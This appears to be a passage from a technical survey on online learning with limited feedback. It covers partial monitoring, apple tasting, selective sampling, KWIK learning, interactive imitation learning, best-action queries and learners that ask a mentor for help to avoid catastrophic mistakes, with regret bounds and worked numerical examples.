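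The two exponents come from a rough calculation. Suppose one neighbor is better than the other by ε per round. The learner needs about 1/ε² informative rounds to find out which. If it never finds out, it loses up to εT.

- In a hard game each informative round costs a fixed amount, so finding out costs about 1/ε². The adversary does most damage where the two costs are equal, at ε = T^(−1/3), and regret is then of order T^(2/3).
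- In an easy game the informative action is one of the two candidates, so using it costs at most ε per round and about 1/ε in total. The costs are equal at ε = T^(−1/2), and regret is of order √T.

Label-efficient prediction is always on the hard side if queries have a positive price, because its effective asking price is 1/2 + c.

### How the classification came about

Classifying partial monitoring games by their achievable regret took almost two decades. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2000), in *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss*, started from practical problems such as a factory that can test an item only by destroying it. They proved that, in each game, either the learner can keep its regret to order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, or some sequence forces linear regret on every learner. Their algorithm reconstructs the losses from the signals and feeds them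 to exponential weights. It also occasionally plays an action chosen at random, so that it keeps getting information from all of them.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the exponent to 2/3 in 2006 and showed that it cannot be improved in general. They also found many games with regret of order √T and asked exactly which games have this rate. In 2010, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári answered this for games with two outcomes. In 2011 they introduced local observability and classified finite games in which the outcomes are random draws from a fixed distribution. Bartók notes that this established that the finite version of the shop's pricing problem is a hard game. Foster and Rakhlin then gave an algorithm for locally observable games against an adversary, and a 2014 paper by Bartók and co-authors covered nearly all finite games.

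The remaining games were those with an action that is never the only best one, such as asking when c is exactly 1/2. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered these games in 2018 and corrected errors in the earlier proofs. They then removed the last logarithmic factor from the √T bound in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019).

Work from 2025 and 2026 improves on earlier results without changing the exponents. A game's class does not determine the constant in front of the rate, and that constant can be very large. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) describes a learner whose signal is ε times its own loss plus 1 − ε times the average loss of all actions. The difference between two actions' signals, divided by ε, is exactly the difference between their losses, so the game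 is easy for every positive ε. But at ε = 0.01 the learner has to multiply the signal differences by 100. The paper proves bounds that show such constants explicitly. These bounds also cover games with infinitely many outcomes, as long as losses and signals are linear in the outcome. For infinite games without that structure, the paper cites a 2022 result by Lattimore that every exponent between 1/2 and 1 occurs.

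Comparing the learner with the best fixed action is also a limitation, because a good spam filter chooses its action after reading the email. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (October 2026) let the learner see an input in each round and compare it with the best action for that input. They assume that the outcome is random, with probabilities that depend on the input, and that the learner has a class of models containing the true one. Earlier methods for this setting were either impractical to compute or limited to simple models such as generalized linear ones. Theirs are the first that are practical to compute with general models, and they achieve the exponents 1/2 and 2/3. In the hard class, the learner usually takes the action that looks best, but in a small fraction of rounds it picks an action uniformly at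 random. In the easy class, it plays actions with higher estimated losses less often and needs no separate exploration.

### Apple tasting

In some games a learner gets feedback without asking anyone for it, but only when it gives one of its two possible answers. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named this problem apple tasting. The learner sees a sequence of apples and either tastes or discards each one. It loses 1 if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, and only tasting shows whether the apple was good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions predictions of reoffending as an example. If a court keeps someone in prison because of such a prediction, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended.

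Unlike a query that incurs extra loss, tasting an apple can be the best action as well as the informative one. Tasting and discarding have the same expected loss when half of the apples are good, and tasting reveals the outcome, so the game is locally observable and regret is of order √T. The learner has to taste only slightly more often than its current estimate of the apples' quality would justify.

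Balagopalan and colleagues treat the choice between two language models as apple tasting. A service can pass on the answer of a cheap, weak model and never learn whether it was right, or use a strong model, whose answer they take to be correct, at a cost of 1. A wrong answer from the weak model costs between 1.8 and 3.3 in their experiments. On 12,648 questions, their method had a lower total cost than an earlier algorithm for easy games at every setting, although they tuned all the methods with hindsight. A simple learner that explores first and then commits also did fairly well despite its worse rate of T^(2/3), so asymptotic rates can be a poor guide to a run of this length. The researchers attribute that learner's performance to the small number of questions relative to the 138 numbers that describe each one.

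With policy classes in place of fixed actions, one-sided feedback (apple tasting) matters most in the realizable case. Without realizability, Raman and colleagues show that the best possible regret lies between √(dT/8) and 3√(dT log T), where d is the Littlestone dimension, so one-sided feedback increases regret by at most a logarithmic factor over full feedback. In the realizable case, the number of mistakes is either bounded or linear in T with full feedback, but it can also be of order √T with one-sided feedback.

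Suppose exactly one of infinitely many varieties of apple is good. With full feedback, the learner can discard every apple until it learns that it threw away a good one. It then knows the good variety, so it makes only one mistake. In apple tasting, the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so it has to taste now and then, say with probability p. Over T rounds, it tastes at most pT rotten apples on average, and discards about 1/p good ones before it first tastes one. With p = 1/√T, the total is at most 2√T mistakes on average, or 2,000 in a million rounds. If instead exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it finds the rotten variety, and so make only one mistake. The Littlestone dimension is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference, and Raman and colleagues define a new measure that does.

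Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's general bound has the same form. If a learner with full feedback wrongly accepts at most M₊ times and wrongly rejects at most M₋ times, it can be converted into an apple taster that makes at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) expected mistakes. The second term is the minimum over B of B + T × M₋/B, the same sum as for a perfect expert when each query counts as one mistake. Their conversion tastes at random, but Chase and Mehalel proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) that deterministic learners can also succeed in the realizable case.

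The learner gains much more if it can choose the order of the apples. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that the VC dimension then determines whether learning is possible, instead of the Littlestone dimension. For example, thresholds on spot size are unlearnable when an adversary picks the inputs, but a learner that has all the scans in advance makes at most one mistake. It refers patients in order, starting with the largest spot, until a referral proves wrong, then sends the rest home because their spots are no larger. Choosing the order helps less with the single good variety, where the rate is still √T up to logarithmic factors.

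### The mentor as an action with a price

A mentor fits into the loss matrix as one more row. If the mentor decides the case when asked, every entry in that row is a constant c, which accounts for the mentor's time. With two possible answers and a loss of 1 for each mistake, handing over the doubtful cases can be a sensible permanent policy when c is below 1/2. When c is above 1/2, the learner does better to guess on the current case, so it asks only to improve its later guesses.

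The framework fits less well when some mistakes matter more than others. The matrices are the same in every round, so a wrong answer about a newsletter counts as much as one about a medical appointment. Balagopalan and colleagues name losses that vary with the input as an open problem for their method. The framework also assumes that losses are bounded and add up. At c = 1, the forecaster in the table stops at 13,205 queries and allows up to 26,410 extra mistakes, which is right for a spam filter because further queries would add more to the total loss than the mistakes they prevent.

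Increasing the loss for a mistake doesn't fundamentally change this. Suppose a query still has a loss of 1 but a mistake has a loss of 1,000. A query's loss is then only 0.001 times that of a mistake, so the forecaster asks in every round. But it acts before it hears the answer, so its bound still allows 3,035 extra mistakes, each with a loss of 1,000. The loss matrix can't represent an irreparable error, however large its entries, because every round of a partial monitoring game has the same actions with the same losses, whatever the learner has done before.

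## Asking only where the answer is in doubt

A learner that asks at random wastes many queries on rounds where it could have worked out the answer itself. If one of 100 experts is perfect, random asking still allows up to 600 mistakes in a million rounds with 10,000 queries. Selective sampling means looking at the input before choosing whether to ask. The simplest version asks only when the experts with no known mistakes disagree. Each query eliminates at least one expert, so the learner needs at most 99 queries. In all other rounds the remaining experts agree, and since one of them is perfect, the learner can safely copy their answer.

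If the learner has to answer before it sees the label, it may still guess wrong in the rounds where it asks. If it follows the majority, it makes at most six such mistakes, the same limit as with full feedback.

Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, count mistakes only in rounds where the learner does not ask, because in some applications it can wait for the answer before acting. By that count the rule makes no mistakes. They also show that its N − 1 queries are essentially necessary for any learner whose expected mistakes stay bounded as the game goes on. Their adversary has one remaining expert predict 1 and all the others predict 0 in every round until the learner asks. If the learner is certain to ask eventually, the adversary sets the label to 0, and the query eliminates only one expert. If the learner might never ask, the adversary sets the label to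 1, and the mistakes accumulate without limit.

With a smaller budget of B queries, where B is at most N/3, the adversary can force at least 2T/(9B) mistakes on average. A learner that queries with probability B/T, but only in rounds where the remaining experts disagree, makes at most (T − B)(log₂ N)/B mistakes on average. For N = 100 experts, B = 30 queries and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 7,400 mistakes and the upper bound is about 221,000.

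Helmbold and Panizza compute the optimal strategy for a hard cap on queries by working backwards from the end of the game. With three experts, ten rounds and one query, if the experts split two to one in the first round, the learner should ask with probability 2/11 and otherwise follow the majority. If it asks and the majority is right, two experts remain and it has to guess for nine rounds, making 4.5 mistakes on average. If it doesn't ask and the majority is wrong, it makes a mistake right away. With probability 2/11, the expected total is three mistakes whichever side is right. When the experts split evenly, the learner should always ask if it has a query left.

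### Thresholds: 28 queries in a million rounds

A bound of N − 1 is useless for an infinite class such as the threshold policies, which refer a patient if the spot on the scan is at least a certain size. But the same rule works very well if the inputs are random. Suppose the spot sizes are independent uniform draws from [0,1] and the mentor applies a fixed cut-off. The learner stores the size of the largest spot for which the mentor has sent a patient home and the smallest for which the mentor has referred one. It asks only about spots between these two sizes and can infer the mentor's answer for all others, so it never makes a mistake.

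Banerjee, Halpern and Peters, in *Always Asking for Labels is Optimal (in a well-studied setting)*, count the queries as follows:

1. By round t the learner knows the right answer for all t − 1 earlier inputs, because it either asked or worked it out.
2. It therefore asks in round t only if the new input is closer to the cut-off than every earlier input on the same side.
3. At most two of the first t inputs are the closest on their side. The newest is equally likely to have any rank by size, so it is one of those two with probability at most 2/t.
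4. The expected number of queries is therefore at most 1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/T, which is at most 2 ln T + 1.

That is about 28 queries in a million rounds, half of them in the first thousand rounds. A billion rounds take only about 14 more. A learner that used all 28 queries in the first 28 rounds would still be unsure about 7% of the range on average. Even if it then placed its cut-off in the middle of that uncertain part, it would make about 17,000 mistakes in the remaining rounds.

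The argument uses only the order of the inputs, so it holds for any continuous distribution, and the learner needs to know neither the distribution nor T. The learner also doesn't need to ask at random, because the remaining policies already determine the labels in the rounds it skips. Random asking protects a learner when those labels could be anything.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no learner can keep the sum of its queries and mistakes below order ln T. After t rounds, even a learner that had seen every label would be unsure of the answer in a gap of about 1/t around the cut-off. An adversary who picks the inputs can use the halving attack to put every input in that gap, so the learner has to ask every time.

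### When almost every input is in doubt

Random inputs do not always keep the number of queries small. Suppose the mentor refers only patients whose spot size lies in an interval of width 0.001, and the class contains all intervals. Until the learner sees its first referral, any new spot could be inside the interval, so it asks in every round, about 1,000 times on average. After that, at most four inputs mark the edges of the interval, and about 30 more queries are enough for a million rounds.

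Banerjee and colleagues give an example in which a learner following the rule never stops asking. The inputs are random points on the two branches of the curve y = 1/x, the policies are all the straight lines that divide the plane, and the correct line separates the branches. Because each branch is curved, some line can always separate the newest point from the rest of its branch without contradicting any earlier answer, so the learner is never certain and has to ask. Yet the VC dimension is only 3, so a learner that asked about a random sample would soon be right nearly all the time.

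The disagreement coefficient θ measures how severe this problem is. Take all policies that differ from the mentor's on at most a share r of the inputs, and find the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. θ is the largest possible ratio of the second share to r. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, gives these values:

| Policies | Inputs | θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
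| Thresholds | uniform on [0,1] | 2 |
| Intervals, where the correct one has width w | uniform on [0,1] | 1/w or 4, whichever is larger |
| Linear separators through the origin, n dimensions | uniform on a sphere | between 0.79√n and 3.14√n |

For thresholds, the policies within r of the correct one have cut-offs up to r away on either side, so they disagree on a stretch of length 2r. For the lines and the curve, θ is infinite.

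A rough calculation shows how θ affects the number of queries. After t rounds the learner knows t correct labels, so every policy that still fits them errs on at most about a (d ln t)/t share of the inputs, where d is the VC dimension. (*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) states this standard fact for linear separators.) The next input is in doubt with probability at most θ times that share. Summing this over all T rounds gives on the order of θd(ln T)² queries, and the learner makes no mistakes.

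For linear separators through the origin, Banerjee and colleagues prove the sharper query count of n^(3/2) ln T, up to a constant. They also show that no learner can get the sum of queries and mistakes below order n ln T. A learner that never errs needs the extra factor of √n in queries because it must ask whenever the earlier answers leave the label undetermined. It is open whether a learner that avoids mistakes only with high probability also needs this factor.

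The coefficient is known for few of the classes people use in practice, though *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) now bounds it for decision trees. Less is known about learners that accept some mistakes in return for fewer queries. *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (Hanneke and Yang, 2021) studies the best possible trade-off for random inputs.

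### "I don't know" as an answer

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a model of learning without guessing, which they called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. An adversary chooses the inputs, and for each one the learner must either give an answer or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be correct, or within a set tolerance if it is a number. The learner's score is how often it says "I don't know". In some forms of active learning, learners can make up their own questions, and the Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* mentions that they may ask people weird questions instead of informative ones. KWIK avoids this problem because the learner can't make up its own questions.

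For N policies, the learner again outputs "I don't know" N − 1 times in the worst case. Some infinite classes are much easier. If the answer is an exact linear function of n numbers, the learner can calculate the answer whenever the input is a linear combination of earlier inputs, so it outputs "I don't know" at most n times. Thresholds have no finite bound because of the halving attack.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum asked in 2010 how many "don't know" answers a learner can save if it may make a fixed number of mistakes. Their learner finds out whenever it has made one. For 100 policies, one of them always right, and an adversary that can split them however it likes, the best possible numbers are:

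| Mistakes allowed | "Don't know" answers needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner at first follows the majority whenever at most 13 policies dissent. If the majority is wrong, at most 13 policies remain, and the learner can avoid another mistake by saying "I don't know" at most 12 times. If more than 13 dissent, it says "I don't know", and the correct answer eliminates at least 14 policies. The limit of 13 falls by one after each "I don't know".

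These numbers are independent of T only because the learner is told about its mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza's learner gets no feedback in rounds where it doesn't ask. With 12 queries and 100 experts, their lower bound is about 18,500 mistakes in a million rounds, compared with one mistake here.

### Asking more often when the experts are split

If no expert is perfect, the learner can't discard an expert after one mistake, and some experts will nearly always disagree. Castro and colleagues therefore weight the disagreement. Their learner keeps Hedge's weights, and A is the share of the total weight on experts who predict 1. It predicts 1 with probability A and asks with probability

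4A(1 − A) + η/3

capped at 1. When the weights are evenly split, it always asks. At A = 0.9 it asks in about 36% of rounds and at A = 0.99 in about 4%, not counting the small term η/3. As in random querying, it divides each observed loss by the probability of asking.

The expression 4A(1 − A) comes from the regret proof. The tighter analysis of Hedge adds η/8 to the regret bound in every round, but only an evenly split round requires that much. If the learner always asks, a round with share A requires only about ηA(1 − A)/2. Asking with probability q makes the estimates noisier and raises this to ηA(1 − A)/(2q), which is at most η/8 when q is at least 4A(1 − A). The term η/3 covers the approximation. Expected regret is therefore still at most √((T/2) ln N), the same bound as for a learner that sees every label.

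On difficult sequences the learner has to ask in a constant fraction of the rounds to achieve this. It saves labels if one expert is clearly best, meaning that its expected loss in every round is at least Δ lower than every other expert's. After roughly 1/(ηΔ²) rounds, that expert has nearly all the weight, and the learner then asks only at a rate of order η. With the usual η, of order 1/√T, the learner makes about √T/Δ² queries in total, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, that is 100,000 queries. However, the constants in the theorem are large. With 100 experts, its bound for this case is more than a million queries, so it guarantees no saving until T is much larger.

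In simulations the method does better than this suggests. Castro and colleagues ran it for 50,000 rounds with 225 experts, each a threshold on [0,1], and averaged the results over 500 runs. The inputs were uniform and the labels noisy, with more noise near the true cut-off. Even the best expert erred in 37.5% of rounds in one version of the experiment and about 26% in the other. The learner asked for labels in a small fraction of the rounds, but its regret was only slightly higher than when it saw every label.

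The theorem can't explain this result, because neighboring thresholds are almost equally good. In the noisier version, Δ is only about 0.00001. But neighboring thresholds also agree on nearly all inputs, so the learner rarely needs to know which is best. As the number of labels grew, average regret fell about as fast as theory allows for learners that can choose their inputs freely. Castro and colleagues say their bounds are too loose to account for this.

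### Noisy experts and the margin

So far the experts have been candidate rules, and the adversary has chosen the labels. In practice the label often comes from a person who sometimes gives different answers to the same question. A learner that discards every policy that contradicts an answer would then eventually discard the right one.

In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) assume that the expert draws each answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. The learner has a class of models for these probabilities, one of which is correct. The learner tries to match the expert's most likely answer, so it can become more reliable than the expert.

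The margin of an input is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. An expert who says "refer" 60% of the time and "send home" 40% has a margin of 0.2. The learner fits a model to the answers it has received and asks in two steps:

1. It considers all models that are close to its own predictions on the inputs it has asked about, and finds how far any of them differs from its current model on the new input.
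2. It asks if that difference is large enough to change which answer is most likely.

Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the expert's margin is at most ε, and R the regret of the learner's model-fitting method, which is of order ln N for N models and n ln T for linear functions of n numbers. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove

regret ≤ εT_ε + R/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + R × E/ε²

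for whichever ε gives the smallest value. An input with a small margin may cost a query every time it comes up, but a wrong answer to it adds little to regret, because the expert is nearly indifferent. For the other inputs, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to find out which one is more likely.

E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of inputs that can keep surprising the learner. For each input, some model is close to the truth on all earlier inputs but differs from it by more than ε on this one. E is at most N − 1 for N models and of order n for linear functions in n dimensions. With 10 dimensions, a million rounds and a margin that always exceeds 0.2, the formulas give a regret of about 700 and about 35,000 queries.

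Some dependence on a quantity like E is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models for which any learner that asks fewer than √T times has regret of at least √T on some problem, even though the margin is large. For random inputs, E can be replaced with a version of the disagreement coefficient that is never larger than the eluder dimension.

Inputs with very small margins usually exist, but they may be rare. Tsybakov's noise condition states this as a formula in which the share of inputs with a margin of at most ε is at most a constant times ε^ρ. A larger ρ means fewer doubtful inputs, and ρ = 0 means no restriction. For random inputs, Sekhari and colleagues obtain these rates, shown without R, θ, constants and logarithms:

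| ρ | Regret | Queries | For T = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | T^(1/2) | T | 1,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 1 | T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) | 100 and 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(1/4) | T^(1/2) | 32 and 1,000 |

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) sets the goal of sublinear regret with a number of queries logarithmic in T. No fixed ρ in this table achieves that.

### Imitating an expert who is sometimes unsure

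In imitation learning, the learner carries out a task of H steps, such as driving a route, and its actions affect which situations come next. DAgger, a widely used method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), lets the learner act and asks the expert at every step what they would have done. Selective sampling could reduce the number of questions, but the learner's mistakes may lead to situations where the expert is also unsure. For example, a human driver who knows what to do on an ordinary road may not know what to do in a skid the learner caused.

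Sekhari and colleagues solve this by counting small margins only along the path the expert's best policy would have taken. Their learner, RAVIOLI, has regret and query bounds like those above, but with extra factors of H because one wrong action can spoil the rest of an attempt. It can't affect later attempts, since each starts afresh.

They also show that recordings of a noisy expert can't replace asking questions. In some tasks with H steps, a learner that only watches needs on the order of 2^H demonstrations, which is about a billion when H is 30. RAVIOLI's main weakness is computation. It has to find the model that differs most from the current one, which is practical for linear functions but can be intractable for more complex classes, so their neural network experiments use an approximation.

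When the expert is not noisy, whether asking helps depends on whether one counts complete demonstrations or single situations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) cites a proof that, counted by demonstrations, no interactive method beats simple copying in the worst case. It also shows that, counted by situations, an interactive learner can need fewer labels if the expert can recover from the learner's errors with little loss. Its learner asks about one randomly chosen situation per attempt, while the algorithm in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) asks at every step.

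Other recent work offers more practical ways to choose when to ask. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) trains a system that passes cases to one of several experts. In the realizable setting, training needs only on the order of log T queries, because the method also rules out candidates in rounds where it makes no query. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) decides when to ask based on distance from situations the expert has already labeled, rather than disagreement between models. It uses unlabeled data to calibrate the distance at which the learner asks, so the user can set the expected query rate directly.

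A learner can also stop instead of asking. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert from labeled examples and may stop when conditions differ from those in training. With a noisy expert, the paper's method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels to keep its regret in the new conditions and its rate of needless stops in the training conditions each below ε. Learners that must choose a policy from the given class provably need at least on the order of 1/ε³ labels. The optimal rate is still unknown.

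## When the answer arrives before the action

A learner that receives the answer before it acts can avoid a mistake in the current round and improve its later decisions. Russo and colleagues proved that this can greatly reduce regret, even though B queries can prevent at most B mistakes in the rounds where they are made, which may be few in a long game. Beyond a certain budget, ten times as many queries reduce the best possible regret to a tenth or a hundredth, depending on the feedback.

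With a best-action query, the learner asks an oracle which action will have the smallest loss in the current round and gets the answer before it acts. It may do this up to B times. Its regret is still measured against the best fixed expert over all T rounds. Since that expert is rarely the best in every round, the learner can beat it in the rounds where it queries. Suppose the best fixed expert errs in 30% of rounds and, whenever it errs, some other expert is right. A learner that follows the oracle in 100 random rounds makes no mistakes in them, while the best fixed expert makes about 30, so the learner's regret for those rounds is about −30.

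### How queries pay for faster learning

With full feedback, the learner sees the losses of all experts after every round, whether or not it asked. A navigation service, for example, might find out each evening how long every route took, and could also ask a few drivers about the traffic before it recommends a route. Russo and colleagues' learner works as follows:

1. Before the game, it picks B of the T rounds at random.
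2. In those rounds, it asks the oracle and takes the action the oracle names.
3. In all other rounds, it follows an expert drawn by Hedge.
4. After every round, it updates Hedge's weights as usual, but with the learning rate η = B/T if B is large.

The proof compares three totals. H is the expected loss Hedge would have without queries, S is the loss of the best fixed expert, and M is the sum of each round's smallest loss, which a learner would achieve by asking every round.

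1. The query rounds are random and don't affect Hedge's weights, so the learner's expected loss is (1 − B/T)H + (B/T)M.
2. Subtracting S gives regret = (1 − B/T)(H − M) − (S − M).
3. Hedge guarantees that H − M ≤ (S − M + (ln N)/η)/(1 − η).
4. If η = B/T, the factors 1 − B/T and 1 − η cancel, and then so does S − M. What remains is

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η = T ln N / B

The bound in step 3 comes from applying the usual proof to each expert's excess loss over the best expert in that round. It implies that a learning rate of η adds at most about η(S − M) to Hedge's loss. The queries reduce the learner's loss by (B/T)(S − M) relative to the best fixed expert, which offsets the loss added by a learning rate of B/T, however large S − M is. The gain is multiplicative because the learner uses this reduction to learn faster.

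With T = 1,000,000, N = 100 and B = 10,000, the learning rate is 0.01 and the regret bound is about 460, compared with 1,517 for Hedge without queries. If the best fixed expert is also the best in every round, the queries save no loss relative to it, but Hedge finds this expert quickly and falls behind it by at most about 465. If the best fixed expert errs in 30% of rounds and some other expert is right each time, Hedge may fall behind the best fixed expert by about 1,700, but the queries save about 3,000, so total regret is at most about −1,300.

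In this example, T ln N / B is larger than the ordinary Hedge bound when the budget is below about 3,000. The ordinary bound still holds with the usual learning rate, because queries can only lower the expected loss. Regret is therefore of order min(√T, T/B), ignoring the dependence on N.

### When only queries give feedback

If the learner sees losses only in the rounds where it asks, it has to use importance-weighted estimates. These can be as large as T/B, so the factor 1 − η in step 3 becomes 1 − ηT/B. The cancellation now requires the much lower learning rate η = (B/T)², which gives

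expected regret ≤ T² ln N / B²

This is for an expected budget of B. For smaller budgets, the rate for plain labels is better, so regret is of order min(T/√B, T²/B²). *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses this version of Hedge in an agent that avoids catastrophes.

The table shows the rates for a million rounds, without constants or the dependence on N.

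| Queries B | Oracle, with losses visible every round | Oracle, with losses visible only when asking | Plain labels, seen after acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 3,160 |

When only queries give feedback, getting the answer before acting doesn't improve the regret rate until the query budget B reaches the order of T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is one million. With 100 experts, the proved regret bound starts to improve at about 21,000 queries. At 100,000 queries, the bound is about 460, compared with 4,800 when labels arrive after the action.

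If one expert is perfect, random queries with plain labels already limit the learner to 6T/B mistakes, or 60 with 100,000 queries, so the T²/B² bound doesn't help.

### Why these rates are the best possible

The coin-flip losses used to prove Hedge optimal are too easy for a learner with more than about √T queries, because each query reduces its loss by a constant amount on average. A lower bound for larger budgets requires an adversary that makes each query less useful.

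Di Gregorio, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes*, give a simple way to do this. Each expert errs independently with a small probability ξ in each round. A query then saves at most ξ, while the luckiest expert still beats the average by something of order √(Tξ ln N). Regret is therefore at least of order

√(Tξ ln N) − Bξ

up to constants. As ξ falls, the value of the queries shrinks faster than the advantage from luck. The adversary does best with ξ proportional to T ln N / B², and regret is then of order T ln N / B, which matches the upper bound. For two experts, a normal approximation gives a minimum regret of about 0.08T/B. That is 8 in a million rounds with 10,000 queries, compared with an upper bound of 69.

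When only queries give feedback, the adversary can also exploit the learner's lack of information. Russo and colleagues use two experts who disagree in only a small share 2q of the rounds, with one of them right slightly more often, by a margin of 2ε per round. A query saves about q. After B queries the learner still can't reliably tell which expert is better if ε is below about √(q/B), and this costs it about εT. Setting q = Bε² gives a regret of order

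εT − B²ε²

The maximum is T²/(4B²), at ε = T/(2B²). This requires q = T²/(4B³). Since q can't be larger than about 1/4, the argument applies only when B is at least about T^(2/3). With smaller budgets, the adversary keeps q at 1/4 and the rate is T/√B.

Both constructions draw their losses at random from a fixed distribution, so the limits hold even without an adversary that plans ahead. In that easier setting, simpler learners reach the same rates in T and B, up to logarithmic factors. With full feedback, the learner can copy the expert with the best record so far, a strategy that fails against an adversary. If only queries give feedback, the learner can use all its queries at the start and then commit to the expert that looked best.

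### Comparing two options, with a fallible oracle

An oracle that identifies the best of all N actions may be hard to find. Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2022), in *Online Learning and Bandits with Queried Hints*, had already shown that a much weaker oracle is enough if the learner can query it in every round. Before acting, their learner names two options and learns which will do better. With N experts, this keeps regret to order ln N, no matter how many rounds are played. A learner that sees every expert's loss, but only after acting, cannot avoid regret of order √(T ln N) over T rounds.

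Di Gregorio and colleagues combine these comparisons with a limited budget, and they allow the oracle to be wrong with probability δ. Regret is then of order

min(√(T ln N), T ln N / (B × |1 − 2δ|))

and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An oracle that is wrong 10% of the time raises the second term by a quarter, and one that is wrong 40% of the time makes it five times as large. At 50% the answers are worthless. An oracle that is always wrong is as good as one that is always right, because the learner can do the opposite of what it hears.

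The learner draws two experts independently according to Hedge's weights and asks which will have the smaller loss. Suppose experts with half of the total weight are about to lose 1 and the rest 0. Following one random expert has an expected loss of 1/2, but following the better of two has an expected loss of only 1/4, because both have to be wrong. In general, a correct comparison lowers the expected loss by at least the variance of the experts' losses under the current weights. Hedge's regret is of order √(V ln N), where V is the sum of these variances over all rounds, so with correct answers total regret is at most of order

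√(V ln N) − (B/T)V

Hedge does well by itself when the experts differ little, and the comparisons save more when they differ a lot. Even in the worst case for V, regret is of order T ln N / B.

The learner doesn't need δ as an input. It runs a second copy of Hedge with only two options, following the oracle or doing the opposite, and updates it after each query.

However, the proved constants are large. The theorem's bound includes 25 T ln N / B, so with 100 experts and a million rounds it improves on plain Hedge only above about 76,000 queries, even if the oracle is always right. The theorem also assumes that δ is the same in every round, but a human reviewer is more likely to be wrong about unusual cases, and perhaps wrong in the same way each time.

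Whether the adversary can predict the queries matters more than moderate noise. If it knows when the learner will ask, it can set all losses in those rounds to zero, so the answers prevent no loss. Di Gregorio and colleagues point out that the best possible regret with B queries in T rounds is then of order √(T − B). For 10,000 queries in a million rounds, √(T − B) is about 995, compared with 1,000 without queries. All the faster rates therefore assume that the adversary sets each round's losses without knowing whether the learner will ask in that round.

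### Bandit feedback

Russo and colleagues left open whether best-action queries also help under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues settled this in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026). Against an adversary, regret is still at least of order √(T − B), so a modest budget makes almost no difference. The same is true for random losses if the losses of different actions in the same round can be correlated.

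Their example has two actions, each best in half of the rounds. The left action is almost as good as the right one even when it isn't best, while the right action is noticeably worse in the rounds it loses. The left action is therefore better on average, but a learner that follows the oracle sees only the winning action's loss, which looks the same whichever action is better on average. The queries don't reduce the loss much either, because the left action is never far from the best. With full feedback, the learner could compare the two losses within a round, where they share most of their noise.

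If losses are independent across actions and rounds, queries help again. The best possible regret for N actions is of order min(NT/B, √(N(T − B))), up to logarithmic factors. With ten actions and 100,000 queries in a million rounds, that is about 100, compared with about 3,000 for a learner without queries. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' learner asks in the first B rounds, learns nothing from them, and then runs a standard bandit algorithm that benefits from low variance. When losses vary a lot, each query greatly reduces regret, because the best of several independent draws is much better than a typical one. When they vary little, the bandit algorithm needs few trials to find a good action.

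### Savings cannot offset an irreparable mistake

The faster rates depend on a comparator that is sometimes wrong. In the safety results, the comparator is the mentor, so a learner that copies the mentor's answer has zero regret in that round. The query prevents a mistake, but it can't produce negative regret to offset mistakes in other rounds.

As in partial monitoring, losses are bounded and add up, so a lower loss in one round can make up for a mistake in another. In the example with a regret of −1,300, the learner may still make about 1,700 more mistakes than the best expert in the rounds where it doesn't ask. A navigation service can accept this because its queries prevent about 3,000 bad recommendations in other rounds, but in surgery, preventing other mistakes couldn't make up for a fatal one. The learner also asks at random, so with 10,000 queries in a million rounds, it has a 1%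 chance of asking in any given round, however dangerous that round is.

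## Why few queries cannot prevent catastrophe in general

A sum of losses can't represent an irreparable error, so Plaut and colleagues multiply payoffs in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of all T payoffs is the agent's chance of surviving the whole game. This holds even if the risks in different rounds depend on each other, because each payoff assumes survival up to that point.

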